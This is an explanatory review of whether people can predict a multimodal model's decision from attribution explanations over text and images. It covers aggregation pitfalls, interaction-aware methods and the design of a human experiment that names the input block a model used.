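# Can people predict a multimodal model's decision from its explanations? Human tests of attributions over text and images

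## What it means to predict a model's decision from its explanation

A multimodal model takes text and images and produces an answer or a label. An attribution is an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to that output. One way to test whether attributions are useful is to show them to people and count how often those people can work out the model's output.

In a hypothetical trial, a model gets the question "In what year did the bridge open?" along with a paragraph on how the bridge was built, a paragraph on the ferry it replaced, a photograph of a plaque, and a map of the river. The model answers. The experimenter hides the answer and shows a reader the question, the four items and the attribution, drawn as shading over the words and over small patches of the images, darker where the score is higher. The plaque and a date in the first paragraph are fairly dark,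 and grey is scattered over everything else. The reader has to say which of the four items the model used.

Each of those items is an input block, a unit of the input that a reader can point to, such as a sentence, a paragraph, an image or a region of an image. Most attribution methods score much smaller pieces, so either software or the reader has to combine the scores for each block. If software adds them up and shows the totals as four bars, the reader only has to find the longest bar, and the trial mostly tests the method. If the reader combines the scores by eye, the trial also tests how well the reader can do that.

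### Where the scores come from

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes attribution as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into contributions from its input features. Four families of methods matter here. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each part of the input changed very slightly. Perturbation methods mask or alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. Shapley methods average a part's effect over the different combinations of other parts that could be present, following a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Attention methods read off the weights that the model's layers give to each position in the input.

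People disagree about how far to trust attention. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) warns that attention weights alone may not track the model's output. But in *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) added up attention over whole passages and images, and on all three models they tried, hiding the top-scoring blocks hurt the model's response more than hiding random ones. So attention carries some information about what the model uses, at least at the level of blocks. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, such as what an "absent" feature looks like. When a reader fails a trial, the cause may therefore be inaccurate scores rather than a misreading of them.

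### Tests with people, and what they ask

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people doing real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but gives them a simplified task. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and scores explanations by a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features they involve.

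The bridge trial and the other reader experiments on multimodal attributions are human-grounded. Because lay people can do the task, researchers can draw on a larger and cheaper pool of participants. However, success on a simplified task may not carry over to a hospital or a courtroom, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list as an open problem which features of the real task a simplified one must keep. Even simplified experiments are scarce for multimodal models. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review of explainability for attention-based multimodal models, found only three publications that reported human evaluations.

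Researchers have given readers four different jobs, and an accuracy on one of them can't be compared directly with an accuracy on another.

In the bridge trial, participants have to name the block the model used. The closest published study, *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), used neither images nor attributions. It took the step-by-step text that some models write before answering, marked one sentence as the target and four earlier sentences as candidates, and asked 80 people which candidate's removal would change the target. They picked the right one 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

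Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term forward simulation for a task in which a person gets an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. People find it hard not to answer the question themselves. The instructions in *VisionLogic* (2025), a study of image models, told participants to focus on the AI's behaviour and ignore what they thought was correct. Simulatability is how well a reader can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. *MultiViz* (2022) measured it for multimodal models with 21 participants, three for each of seven versions of the explanation.

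Studies differ in whether participants can see the explanation while predicting the model's decision. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the explanation on screen and hid only the classification. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) showed explanations while participants were learning but removed them before the predictions, because a visible explanation can reveal the model's output.

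Some studies ask people to predict whether a model's output is right. In *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), people saw an image, a question, the correct answer and an explanation, but not the system's answer, and guessed whether the system had got it right. Because they could see the correct answer, this is forward simulation with two options, in which the model gave either that answer or a different one. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022) did nearly the reverse for a text-only system. In the main comparison, readers saw the system's answer and judged whether it was correct, so their own knowledge of the subject could help.

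In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) showed people an input, the model's output and an explanation, then asked them to predict the model's output on an edited version of the input. They called this counterfactual simulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim had used that name for a slightly different task, in which people say what would have to change for the model to produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal changed the task because people's own edits are harder to collect at scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) adopts their version.

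The last job is closely tied to naming the block, because a reader who knows that the model took the year from the plaque should also be able to predict the effect of covering the plaque.

### What counts as using a block

Under the usual definition, a model used a block if removing only that block changes the decision. Asking the model to cite the blocks it used is simpler, but Yan and colleagues point out that a citation is itself generated text, so it isn't evidence that the model used the cited block.

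Deleting a block shifts everything after it, so Yan and colleagues replace it with a placeholder of the same length, such as a black image or a run of blank tokens (the small chunks of text a model processes). They also measure how much the probability of the original response drops, which is a finer test than whether the decision flips.

With two blocks, A and B, there are three ways a decision can depend on them:

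| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole use of A | changes | stays | changes |
| Redundant use (either block suffices) | stays | stays | changes |
| Joint use (both are needed) | changes | changes | changes |

In the bridge example, use is sole if only the plaque gives the opening year. It is redundant if the first paragraph also gives the year and the model can read it from either place. It is joint if the plaque gives the year work began and the paragraph says the work took four years.

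Redundant use is a problem for the definition, because the first two columns alone would imply that the model used neither block, which is wrong. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens in long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, 19.5% of test questions had a second copy of a needed fact outside the place the annotators had marked. In about half of those cases, a copy crossed between text and image, typically as a sentence restating a number from a chart. They then tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on questions whose facts had such copies. Between 41% and 56% of the models' correct answers stayed correct when only the marked place was covered but became wrong when every copy was covered. These percentages are based on only 25 to 32 answers per model, from documents chosen because they contained copies,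 so they show the size of the problem where copies exist, not how common it is overall.

Removing every copy shows that the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues state that no combination of maskings can show that. For a redundant trial, removal therefore can't supply a single right answer to "Which block did the model use?"

How often would that matter? Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten current models the text alone, the image alone, and both, and checked which single input reproduced the answer the model gave with both. For guessing a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, the results were:

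- text alone reproduced the answer in 25.5% of cases
- the poster alone did in 16.9%
- either one did in 19.6%
- neither did in 38.0%, which is joint use

Adding up the last two, a question that demands one block would have had no single correct answer in 57.6% of cases. The joint figure is probably somewhat inflated, because a model names a set of genres and the comparison treated any difference between two sets as a change. The mix also depends heavily on the task. When the text and the image presented the same mathematical function, and the model had to determine its parity, either input sufficed 80.9% of the time and joint use almost vanished, at 0.2%. (Their rule doesn't require removing both inputs, so "either" can include answers that the model would have guessed with neither.)

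An experimenter can keep only trials with one right answer. Levy and colleagues did this by building each question from one candidate whose removal changed the target and three whose removal didn't. This makes scoring simple, but it excludes cases where a multimodal model uses text and image together, which is arguably the reason for having such a model. The experimenter could instead let readers answer "either" or "both", but this changes the number of options and therefore the accuracy expected from guessing.

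### Chance, baseline and gain

Chance level is the accuracy of someone who guesses blindly. It is 25% with four blocks and one right answer, and about 7% with fifteen blocks, the number of passages and images Yan and colleagues gave their models for each document question. These figures assume that the right answers are spread evenly. If the model used the photograph in 40% of trials, a reader who always says "the photograph" scores 40% without looking at anything. Xie and colleagues guarded against this by choosing 50 questions that their system got right and 50 that it got wrong, which fixes chance at 50%.

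People usually predict a model's decision better than chance without an explanation. They read the question, work out which parts of the input they would have used to answer it, and assume the model used the same parts. The no-explanation baseline is the accuracy of readers who do the same task without the explanation. Colin and colleagues ran three two-option tasks, where chance is 50%, and participants who had seen examples of the model's decisions but no explanations scored between 55.7% and 78.6%, depending on the task and how much practice they'd had.

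Explanation gain is readers' accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. In an invented example, readers see four blocks and name the one the model used, so chance accuracy is 25%. If readers get 45% right without the attribution and 60% right with it, the gain is 15 percentage points.

Reporting only the 60% invites a comparison with 25%, which makes the attribution look responsible for 35 points when 20 of them came from readers' common sense. The same 60% would also fit a baseline of 60%, where the attribution did nothing, or 70%, where it misled people. In Xie and colleagues' study, for example, the explanations were simpler sub-questions and the system's answers to them. Readers who had these explanations were right 63.50% of the time, 13.5 points above chance. Readers who saw only the question and the system's answer were right 58.17% of the time, so the explanations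 added 5.3 points.

Researchers measure the baseline in two ways. Hase and Bansal tested the same people before and after showing them explanations, and measured the change in each person's accuracy. Colin and colleagues used separate groups instead, because part of that change may come from practice. They also showed another group a heatmap computed from the image without using the model, to check whether any heatmap at all would help. That group scored about the same as people who saw no heatmap.

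Colin and colleagues also divide accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them, while others subtract. In the invented example, their measure would be 60/45, or about 1.33. A rise from 75% to 90% is also 15 points but gives a ratio of only 1.2. The two measures can therefore rank the same pair of explanations differently, so readers have to check which one a study uses.

Finally, a gain is a difference between two noisy numbers. If each group in the invented example gave 50 answers, the 95% interval around the 15-point gain would be roughly plus or minus 19 points, which includes zero. With 200 answers per group, it would shrink to about plus or minus 10 points. Even that is optimistic, because it treats answers from the same person as independent. The clearest gain Hase and Bansal found was for LIME, a perturbation method, on data about people's incomes. It was 11.25 points over an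 average baseline of 70.74%, with an interval of plus or minus 8.83 points, based on 179 answers.

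## Why explanations spread over text and image are hard to read

A reader in the bridge trial can name the wrong item even if every score is accurate. The answer depends on how the reader or the software adds up the scores, and separate scores for text and image leave out their combined effect.

### Adding up the scores

Suppose the text has ten tokens with a score of 0.05 each, and the image has 100 patches (the small squares into which a model divides an image) with a score of 0.008 each. The image has the higher total score, 0.8 to 0.5, but the text's average score is more than six times the image's. The text also has the highest single score.

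A block's total score can depend on how finely the software divides the image, even though the total seems the natural choice for a trial about whole blocks. If the model simply adds up evidence from separate patches, the total stays the same, because dividing a patch into four splits its score among the pieces. The total can change when the pieces provide evidence only in combination.

An image's total Shapley value can depend on how many patches the software cuts it into, even if the model and the image stay the same. For example, a model might output 1 if it receives a certain word and the entire image, and 0 if anything is missing. Shapley values give equal scores to parts that play the same role, and the scores add up to the difference between the output with everything visible and the output with everything hidden, which here is 1. If the image is a single piece, the word and the image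 get 1/2 each. If the software cuts the image into four patches, there are five equally necessary pieces, so each gets 1/5 and the image's total rises to 4/5. With 99 patches, it reaches 99/100.

An experimenter can avoid this by masking whole blocks and calculating one Shapley value per block. In the example, that gives the word and the image 1/2 each, however fine the grid. The four items in the bridge trial can be visible or hidden in only 16 combinations, so the calculation can be exact. But readers no longer learn which part of the photograph mattered. The method also requires new runs of the model, because adding up the scores in an existing heatmap doesn't generally give the same values.

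Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, turned totals of token scores into a percentage. They calculate a Shapley value φ for every text token and image patch, drop the minus signs, and divide the text's total by the total for both modalities:

text share = Σ|φ| over text tokens / (Σ|φ| over text tokens + Σ|φ| over image patches)

In the example with ten tokens and 100 patches, the text share is 0.5/1.3, or 38%. Parcalabescu and Frank wanted to detect when a model relies mainly on one modality, even if its answer is wrong. Tests that delete the image and measure the change in accuracy miss such cases, because a wrong answer usually stays wrong even if the model used the image.

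A share computed from totals also depends on the grid. Parcalabescu and Frank address this by using more and smaller patches when the text is longer, so that both modalities have about the same number of pieces. For most of their inputs, this means 16 patches. When the numbers are equal, the modality with the larger total also has the larger average, which removes the conflict in the example. But this way of choosing the grid is a convention, and the share may change just because a longer question about the same photograph leads to a finer grid.

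Dropping the signs also hides whether a contribution raises or lowers the model's score. If half of 100 patches score +0.01 and the other half −0.01, the image's net contribution is zero, but its total in the formula is 1. Parcalabescu and Frank chose this deliberately, because they measure whether a modality is active, not the direction of its effect. But someone predicting the model's decision needs to know the direction. In one of the paper's examples, a caption wrongly mentions a keyboard. The word "keyboard" lowered the match score of one model, ALBEF, as it should, but raised the scores of two others, CLIP and LXMERT. The text share counts an increase and a decrease of the same size equally.

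The share also depends on what replaces a missing piece. A special mask token replaces missing text, and black pixels replace missing image patches. One of these may be a more unusual input for the model than the other.

Computing exact Shapley values would take too many model runs, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample combinations of pieces, roughly 80 for a typical caption and image. They expect the errors to average out over a dataset. That holds for signed scores, but taking absolute values turns an error in either direction into a positive contribution, so patches that the model ignores still add to the image's total. If the caption and image had equal numbers of pieces, heavy noise would pull each one's share towards 50%. It is unclear how much this affected their results.

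Other reasonable measures give different answers. When LXMERT answered questions about images, the text share was 51.5%, which looks balanced. But deleting the image cut the model's accuracy from 72.5% to 31%, while deleting the text cut it to 8%, which suggests that the text mattered more. Parcalabescu and Frank reply that such deletions mostly reflect the task, since a question starting with "How many" already implies a numerical answer. That's fair, but it also means that how much the model uses the text depends on how that is defined.

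### What separate scores leave out

Better ways of adding up attributions don't help with interactions. Suppose the input is one text block and one image, and the model outputs 1 if it gives a certain answer and 0 otherwise. With two blocks, a block's Shapley value is the average of its effects when added first and when added second.

If the model needs both the text and the image, adding the text first changes nothing, and adding the image then raises the output from 0 to 1. In the opposite order, adding the text raises the output. Each block therefore has an effect of 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so its attribution is the average, 1/2.

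If either block suffices, whichever comes first raises the output to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each block again gets 1/2.

| | Neither visible | Text only | Image only | Both | Score of each block | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Each adds half | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last column is f(both) − f(text) − f(image) + f(neither), where f is the model's output with only those blocks visible. It is positive when the blocks achieve more together than separately, negative when they duplicate each other, and zero when their effects simply add up. (The bottom row needs an output that can take values in between, such as a probability.)

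Like Shapley values, any method that gives equal scores to interchangeable blocks and makes the scores add up to the output must give each block 1/2 in all three rows. A reader who sees two equally dark blocks therefore can't tell joint use (top row) from redundant use (middle row), or predict what covering one block would do. More skill or time wouldn't help, because the display is identical.

The Shapley value of the text equals its effect on its own, f(text) − f(neither), plus half of the interaction. That is 0 + 1/2 in the top row and 1 − 1/2 in the middle row, so both rows get the same value. Showing two numbers per block would distinguish them. The first is how much f rises when the block is added to nothing, and the second is how much f falls when the block is removed from the full input. The second minus the first is the interaction.

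The interaction between text and image depends on the scale of the output. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.1 with neither block, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. In probabilities, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = +0.4. In log probabilities, it is zero, because each block triples the probability whether or not the other is visible. A claim that text and image interact is therefore incomplete without the scale, and methods use different scales.

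### Attempts to show the interaction

*Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) presents EMAP, the oldest of the methods here, which measures how much a model's accuracy across a whole dataset depends on interactions between text and image. EMAP runs the model on every text in the dataset paired with every image, including mismatched pairs. For each real pair, it adds the text's average output over all images to the image's average output over all texts, then subtracts the overall average. The result is the closest approximation to the model, by squared error, in which text and image contribute only separately.

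If the data are the captions "a dog" and "a cat" with a photograph of each, and the model outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, all of these averages are 1/2. EMAP then predicts 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2 for all four pairs, so it can't distinguish matches from mismatches. In Hessel and Lee's test on artificial data that required combining the two inputs, EMAP reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing. On a standard set of questions about images, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.4%, so the separate contributions of text and image still had some predictive value.

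Hessel and Lee also tried seven tasks not designed to require both modalities, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. On these tasks, removing the interactions often reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all, even for models that could use them. Separate scores for text and image may therefore leave out very little here. But EMAP gives a result for a dataset, and a reader in a trial has to judge one input.

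*MultiViz* works on one input at a time. The user picks a word, such as "birds". The software calculates how sensitive the output is to that word, then uses a second-order gradient to measure how much this sensitivity changes when each part of the image changes slightly. If text and image contribute separately, changing the image can't affect the sensitivity to the word, so the result is exactly zero. If they interact, some parts of the image stand out, ideally the ones showing the birds.

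Let t and v be how visible the text and the image are, from 0 to 1. The product t × v behaves like the model in the table that needs both, and its second-order gradient is +1. The formula t + v − t × v behaves like the model for which either is enough, and its second-order gradient is −1. The sign would distinguish them, but *MultiViz* highlights the parts with the largest gradients regardless of sign. The reader learns that the word and the region interact, but not whether they complement or duplicate each other.

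Two later methods keep the sign and give every word-patch pair a score. Both are designed for CLIP and similar models, which calculate how well a caption matches an image. One network, the image encoder, turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the caption, and the model compares the two lists. A caption without an image has no meaningful match score, so almost everything in the output comes from the interaction between the two.

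*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) starts from the interaction term itself, with a black image and a run of padding tokens as the "missing" inputs. Its method, exCLIP, moves from the black image to the real one and from the padding to the caption in small steps, usually 50. At each step it records how the encoders' outputs respond. It then combines these records into a score for every word and patch. The scores add up to the interaction term, apart from rounding in the steps.

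The scores reflected mismatches as well as matches. In images with two different objects, Moeller and colleagues found that the score between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. A heatmap with one score per patch cannot show this, because the same patch can count for one word and against another.

The derivation requires completely separate encoders for text and image, so it doesn't directly apply to models that mix the two during processing. Moeller and colleagues also score positions in the second-last layer instead of raw pixels and words. By that layer, each position includes information from its neighbours, so the score for a highlighted patch doesn't reflect that spot in the image alone.

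FIxLIP, from Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, needs only the model's outputs. It hides random sets of words and patches, records the match score each time, and looks for the numbers that best reproduce the results in this formula:

match score ≈ constant + scores of the visible pieces + scores of the visible pairs

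The fit now distinguishes the cases that looked identical. For the model that needs both blocks, it gives 0 to each block and +1 to the pair. For the model where either block is enough, it gives 1 to each block and −1 to the pair.

Baniecki and colleagues can also fold the pair scores back into single scores to draw an ordinary heatmap. Each piece then gets its own score plus p times the scores of its pairs, where p is the probability that a piece stays visible during sampling. With p = 0.5, each block again gets 1/2 whether the model needs both blocks or either one suffices. With p = 0.7, which they also use because it keeps the masked images recognisable, each block gets 0.7 when the model needs both and 0.3 when either suffices. But a reader who sees 0.7 still can't tell a joint effect from a separate contribution of that size.

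To test the pair scores, Baniecki and colleagues combined four photographs into one image and wrote a prompt naming up to four of the objects. They then measured how much of the explanation linked each word to the right photograph. Random scores would give 0.25. With four objects named, versions of FIxLIP scored 0.81 to 0.86 and exCLIP scored 0.92. Methods that give one score per piece reached only 0.28 to 0.37. They were unlikely to do well, because a single score per patch doesn't show which word the patch belongs to.

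In a more telling example, FIxLIP's strongest interaction connected the word "doll" in the caption with an image patch showing the word "dollar". The model had apparently matched spellings, and the authors comment that it may have been right for the wrong reasons. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same decomposition to BiomedCLIP, a medical model of this type, where such errors would matter more.

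Neither method scores interactions among more than two inputs. In the bridge example with joint use, the model needs the question, the plaque and the paragraph about the four years of work, and pair scores cannot fully describe its dependence on all three together.

### Words and heatmaps on the same page

Pair scores are also hard to show. An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 5,880 pairs of a token and a patch, or 25,425 pairs if those within the same modality are included. Moeller and colleagues call even their reduced scores "not straightforward to visualize". They let the user select some words or an image region, then add up the scores for that selection and colour the other modality accordingly. FIxLIP has a similar view. Each picture is then readable, but it shows the scores for only one selection, and the user has to know which selection to make. Scores between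 whole blocks are easier to show, because four blocks have six pairs, which fit in a small table.

Ordinary attributions have a simpler display problem, the choice of colour scale. If the software scales each modality separately, the darkest word and the darkest patch look equally dark, whatever their scores. Multiplying all the image scores by ten wouldn't change the display, so the reader can't tell from it which modality contributed more.

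With a shared scale, the information is there but difficult to use. In the example with ten tokens and 100 patches, each patch is 16% as dark as each word. The image still has the larger total, but to see this, the reader has to add up 100 faint squares and compare the sum with the total for ten dark words.

Colours can mislead as well. In the figures of *MM-SHAP*, blue marks pieces that raise the score and red marks pieces that lower it. Moeller and colleagues and Baniecki and colleagues reverse these colours. Anyone who switches between the two schemes without checking the legend will read the explanation backwards.

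That much follows from the arithmetic and the figures, but how readers deal with a mixed display is mostly conjecture. They might focus on the darkest spot and so underrate an image whose evidence is spread out. They might overrate images, because a heatmap covers more of the page than a line of text or because a recognisable object draws their attention. These guesses partly contradict each other, and the papers that introduce the methods don't settle the matter. Baniecki and colleagues leave the usability of FIxLIP to future research. They do cite the user study in *MultiViz* as showing that people need to see interactions, but three participants per version of the explanation is weak evidence for that conclusion.

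An experiment could separate some of these possible causes by showing the same scores to three groups, one with shading on separate scales, one with shading on a shared scale, and one with a single bar per block. If the bars helped a lot, the difficulty would be in adding up the scores. Otherwise, inaccurate scores or missing interactions would be more likely causes.

### Modality shares for models that write

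CLIP produces one number, while the model in the bridge trial generates its answer token by token, and each token can depend on earlier tokens as well as on the input.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, extended their text share measure to vision and language decoders. They calculated Shapley values for each output token, put them on a common scale, averaged them over the output and then applied the same formula. In four fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, the text share was 85% to 97% when the models answered questions about images. But the text includes the question and the instructions, which any model needs in order to answer, so the text share doesn't measure how much of the evidence came from text. The share also varied with the type of output, and was 1 to 30 percentage points lower when the same models explained their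 answers.

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents EAGLE, a method that varies the image and keeps the prompt fixed. EAGLE divides the image into a few dozen regions and ranks them one at a time, each time adding the region that does most to make the output likely when visible and unlikely when hidden. To measure reliance on the image, it then reveals the regions in that order and records the probability of an output token at each step. The score is the sum of the differences between these probabilities and the lowest one.

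EAGLE measures how much a token depends on the image by tracking the token's probability as image regions appear. Chen and colleagues do this because the probability can rise and then fall, which a comparison of the full image with no image would miss. Suppose the probability is 0.5 with no image, goes to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 as regions appear, and returns to 0.5 with the full image. The simple comparison gives zero, but EAGLE adds up how far the probability is above 0.5 at each step, giving 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8, which correctly shows that the image matters. A token whose probability never moves scores zero, and Chen and colleagues take low scores as a sign that the model relied on "language priors", meaning what it expects from the wording and its training.

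The score has no upper limit and grows with the number of regions, so it isn't a percentage and is meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same grid. The published formula starts counting only once the first region is visible. Taken literally, it would give a score of zero to a token that jumps from 0.05 to 0.9 with the first region and then stays there, even though that token depends almost completely on the image.

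For mixed documents, the bigger difficulty is that EAGLE counts several different sources as language. It gives the image a low score whether the model gets the year from the paragraph or from its training. It may also do so if the model first writes "the plaque says 1911" and then repeats 1911 as its answer. EAGLE keeps the earlier output fixed, so the final 1911 is easy to predict from that output, even though the year came from the plaque.

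*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTRACE, a method designed partly to follow such indirect routes. It estimates how much each token contributes to every later one, including tokens in the model's intermediate reasoning, and adds up all the paths from an input token to the output. In one example, the relevant part of the image was an officer's cap. A patch on the cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution alone, 51st by the single strongest path, and 2nd by the sum of all paths.

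VTRACE also addresses the problem of comparing text with images. Yuan, Wang and colleagues found that existing methods pushed image patches down in rankings that also included text. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, two of these methods put no image patches in their top ten, and much of their ranking consisted of option letters, punctuation and words from the question. VTRACE put seven patches in its top ten.

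The software hides all image tokens, then all text tokens, then both, and records how far the log-probability of the response drops each time. It turns these drops into a Shapley value for each modality, then multiplies every image score by the same number so that the text and image totals match the modalities' shares. Suppose the image's share is 40% in the example with ten tokens and 100 patches. The text keeps its total of 0.5, and the image's total falls from 0.8 to 0.33, so each patch goes from 0.008 to about 0.0033. The ranking of the patches stays the same.

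This adjustment removes the arbitrary effect of the grid on the totals, but the measured benefit is small. Yuan, Wang and colleagues restored tokens in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original response became likely again. The average result was 0.610 with the adjustment and 0.602 without it. When they left out the indirect paths, the average dropped to 0.470. The adjustment uses one multiplier for everything visual, so it can correct the balance between the paragraphs and the pictures in the bridge trial, but not between the plaque and the map. Yuan, Wang and colleagues haven't yet tested VTRACE on inputs with several images.

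Because the shares are Shapley values, they split any interaction evenly, so a 50% share for the image can again mean either that the model needed both modalities or that one alone would have been enough. VTRACE already collects the measurements needed to distinguish these cases. The interaction term on the log scale is exactly the drop from hiding the image plus the drop from hiding the text, minus the drop from hiding both. VTRACE could show this number next to the heatmap without running the model again.

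## Experiments in which people name the part of the input a model used

No published experiment appears to have given people attributions over a mix of text and images, asked them which block of the input the model used, and scored their answers against a source that the experimenter had confirmed by removing it from the input. So there are no accuracy figures to compare for attributions over text alone, images alone and both together. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, which covers research from January 2020 to January 2024, describes evaluation in this field as largely unsystematic, with too little attention to how people take in different modalities.

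Two experiments partly test whether people can name the part of a text-and-image input that a model used. *DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) showed people explanations over both text and images and asked what the model had relied on, but had no answer key. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) had an answer key and 200 participants, but explained only the image and asked people to guess the text prompt. Citation benchmarks for long documents, such as *MultAttnAttrib* (2026), use inputs that mix text and images but don't test human readers.

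### Sorting answers by what the model relied on

DIME uses EMAP's averages to split a model's output for a single input into two parts, the separate contributions of text and image and the interaction between them. It then uses LIME to explain each part one modality at a time, which produces a text display and an image display for each part, four in total.

In one example, LXMERT correctly said that a table was made of glass. Plain LIME highlighted parts of the table and a glass bottle. DIME separates the image's own contribution from its interaction with the text. The image's own contribution highlighted the bottle, a wine glass and the table, while the interaction highlighted only the table. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the model answered "glass" because of the table, not the bottle. This conclusion seems too strong, because the two parts add up to the model's output, and the bottle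 still supports "glass" in one of them.

For the experiment, five people with some background in machine learning looked at the same 52 questions about images, together with LXMERT's answers. They first saw the plain LIME explanation and chose what had mattered most:

- the text alone
- the image alone
- the interaction
- both the separate contributions and the interaction

They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Then they saw the DIME explanation and did the same again. Average confidence rose from 2.23 to 3.77. Agreement among the five, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.18 to 0.57.

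Five people can confidently agree on the wrong category, so neither number measures accuracy. People also always saw DIME second, after they had already thought about the example once. DIME has separate displays for the things the categories name, so much of the task is seeing which display has the strongest colours. Plain LIME doesn't show the interaction separately. None of the options fits a case where either the text or the image alone would have been enough.

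Lyu and colleagues had data for which the true contributions were known, but they didn't test people on it. The inputs were two lists of ten random numbers, and the correct label depended on the sum of all the numbers plus an interaction between the lists. DIME's scores correlated with the true contributions at 0.947 to 0.982, compared with 0.627 to 0.700 for plain LIME. Examples like these would make an odd but useful test of whether people can read explanations, because nobody has intuitions about which random numbers a model should use.

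People can largely agree on whether text or images support an answer by using their intuitions, without reading an explanation of a model. In *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025), three annotators looked at news captions with their images and judged whether they could make the prediction from the image alone, the text alone or only the combination. They saw no model explanations, and their alpha values were all above 0.8. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) had earlier reported fairly high agreement on similar judgements, though annotators differed more on sentiment, humour and sarcasm. These tasks differed from the one in *DIME*, so the alphas aren't directly comparable.

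### How to run the missing experiment

Building the blocks is probably the hardest step. If only the plaque gives an opening year, readers will name the plaque without looking at the attribution, and the no-explanation baseline will be close to 100%. One solution is to have the blocks support different answers. *VTK-Bench* (2026) uses cases in which the image supports one answer, the text another and the model's background knowledge a third, so the model's answer shows which source it followed. In the bridge trial, the experimenter could rewrite the first paragraph to give 1908 as the opening year and leave 1911 on the plaque. Readers would then find two years and have little reason to expect the model to use one over the other. However, models may handle contradictory inputs differently from ordinary ones, so a study should probably include both.

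People can also guess which part of the input the model used from the length of the text. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) calculated attributions for the answers of a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, to 47 dermatology cases with an image and a description. The text's average share of the attribution rose from 29.8% in the group with the shortest descriptions to 52.7% in the group with the longest, while the image's fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. The correlation across cases was only 0.36, but a reader who names the text whenever it is long could still do better than chance. The experimenter can prevent this by using long and short texts equally often for each correct answer.

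The experimenter next confirms the source by running the model on the full input and then with each block covered in turn. Suppose the model answers 1911 on the full input, switches to 1908 when the plaque is covered, and still answers 1911 when any one of the other blocks is covered. The correct answer for the trial is then the plaque. Running all 16 combinations of the four blocks also shows whether the model used any blocks redundantly or jointly. If the model samples its answers at random, the experimenter has to repeat each run or turn sampling off.

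The choice of cover for the block also matters. The review *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that removing an input from a fixed model measures the model's sensitivity to that removal, and that an implausible replacement can create a case unlike the training data. A grey rectangle over the plaque might change the answer just because it looks strange. An experimenter could try two kinds of cover, such as a grey rectangle and a blank plaque, and keep only the trials where both give the same result.

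The experimenter then calculates an attribution for the answer 1911. If they reuse the 16 runs that produced the answer key to calculate a Shapley value for each block, the attribution can't be wrong in trials with a single source. That is fine for testing how well people read a display, but testing whether a method identifies the right block requires scores calculated another way, for example from gradients or attention.

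To compare text-only, image-only and mixed explanations, the experimenter would shade the text for one group of readers, the images for a second, both for a third and neither for a fourth. Readers who see shading only on the text can still learn something about the images. If the colour scale is fixed and all the words are pale, they can infer that the model probably used an image. They can't infer this if the software always makes the highest-scoring word dark.

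Readers see the question and the four items but not the model's answer, because if they knew the answer was 1911, they could find it on the plaque and ignore the shading. Hiding the answer makes the trial somewhat artificial, since people who use a model normally see its answer. A second version with the answer visible would be worth running. If readers then name the right item almost every time without an attribution, they don't need one to identify the source.

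Finally, the reader names a source, and the experimenter compares it with the answer key. The group without shading provides the baseline.

### Why readers need "both" and "either"

If readers have to name a single block, even those who understand exactly what the model did will lose points. Suppose the model needs both the paragraph and the plaque in 30% of trials, but the answer key lists only one of them. These readers have to guess in those trials and will be right about half the time. Their expected score is 85%, and the missing 15 points look like mistakes in reading the explanation.

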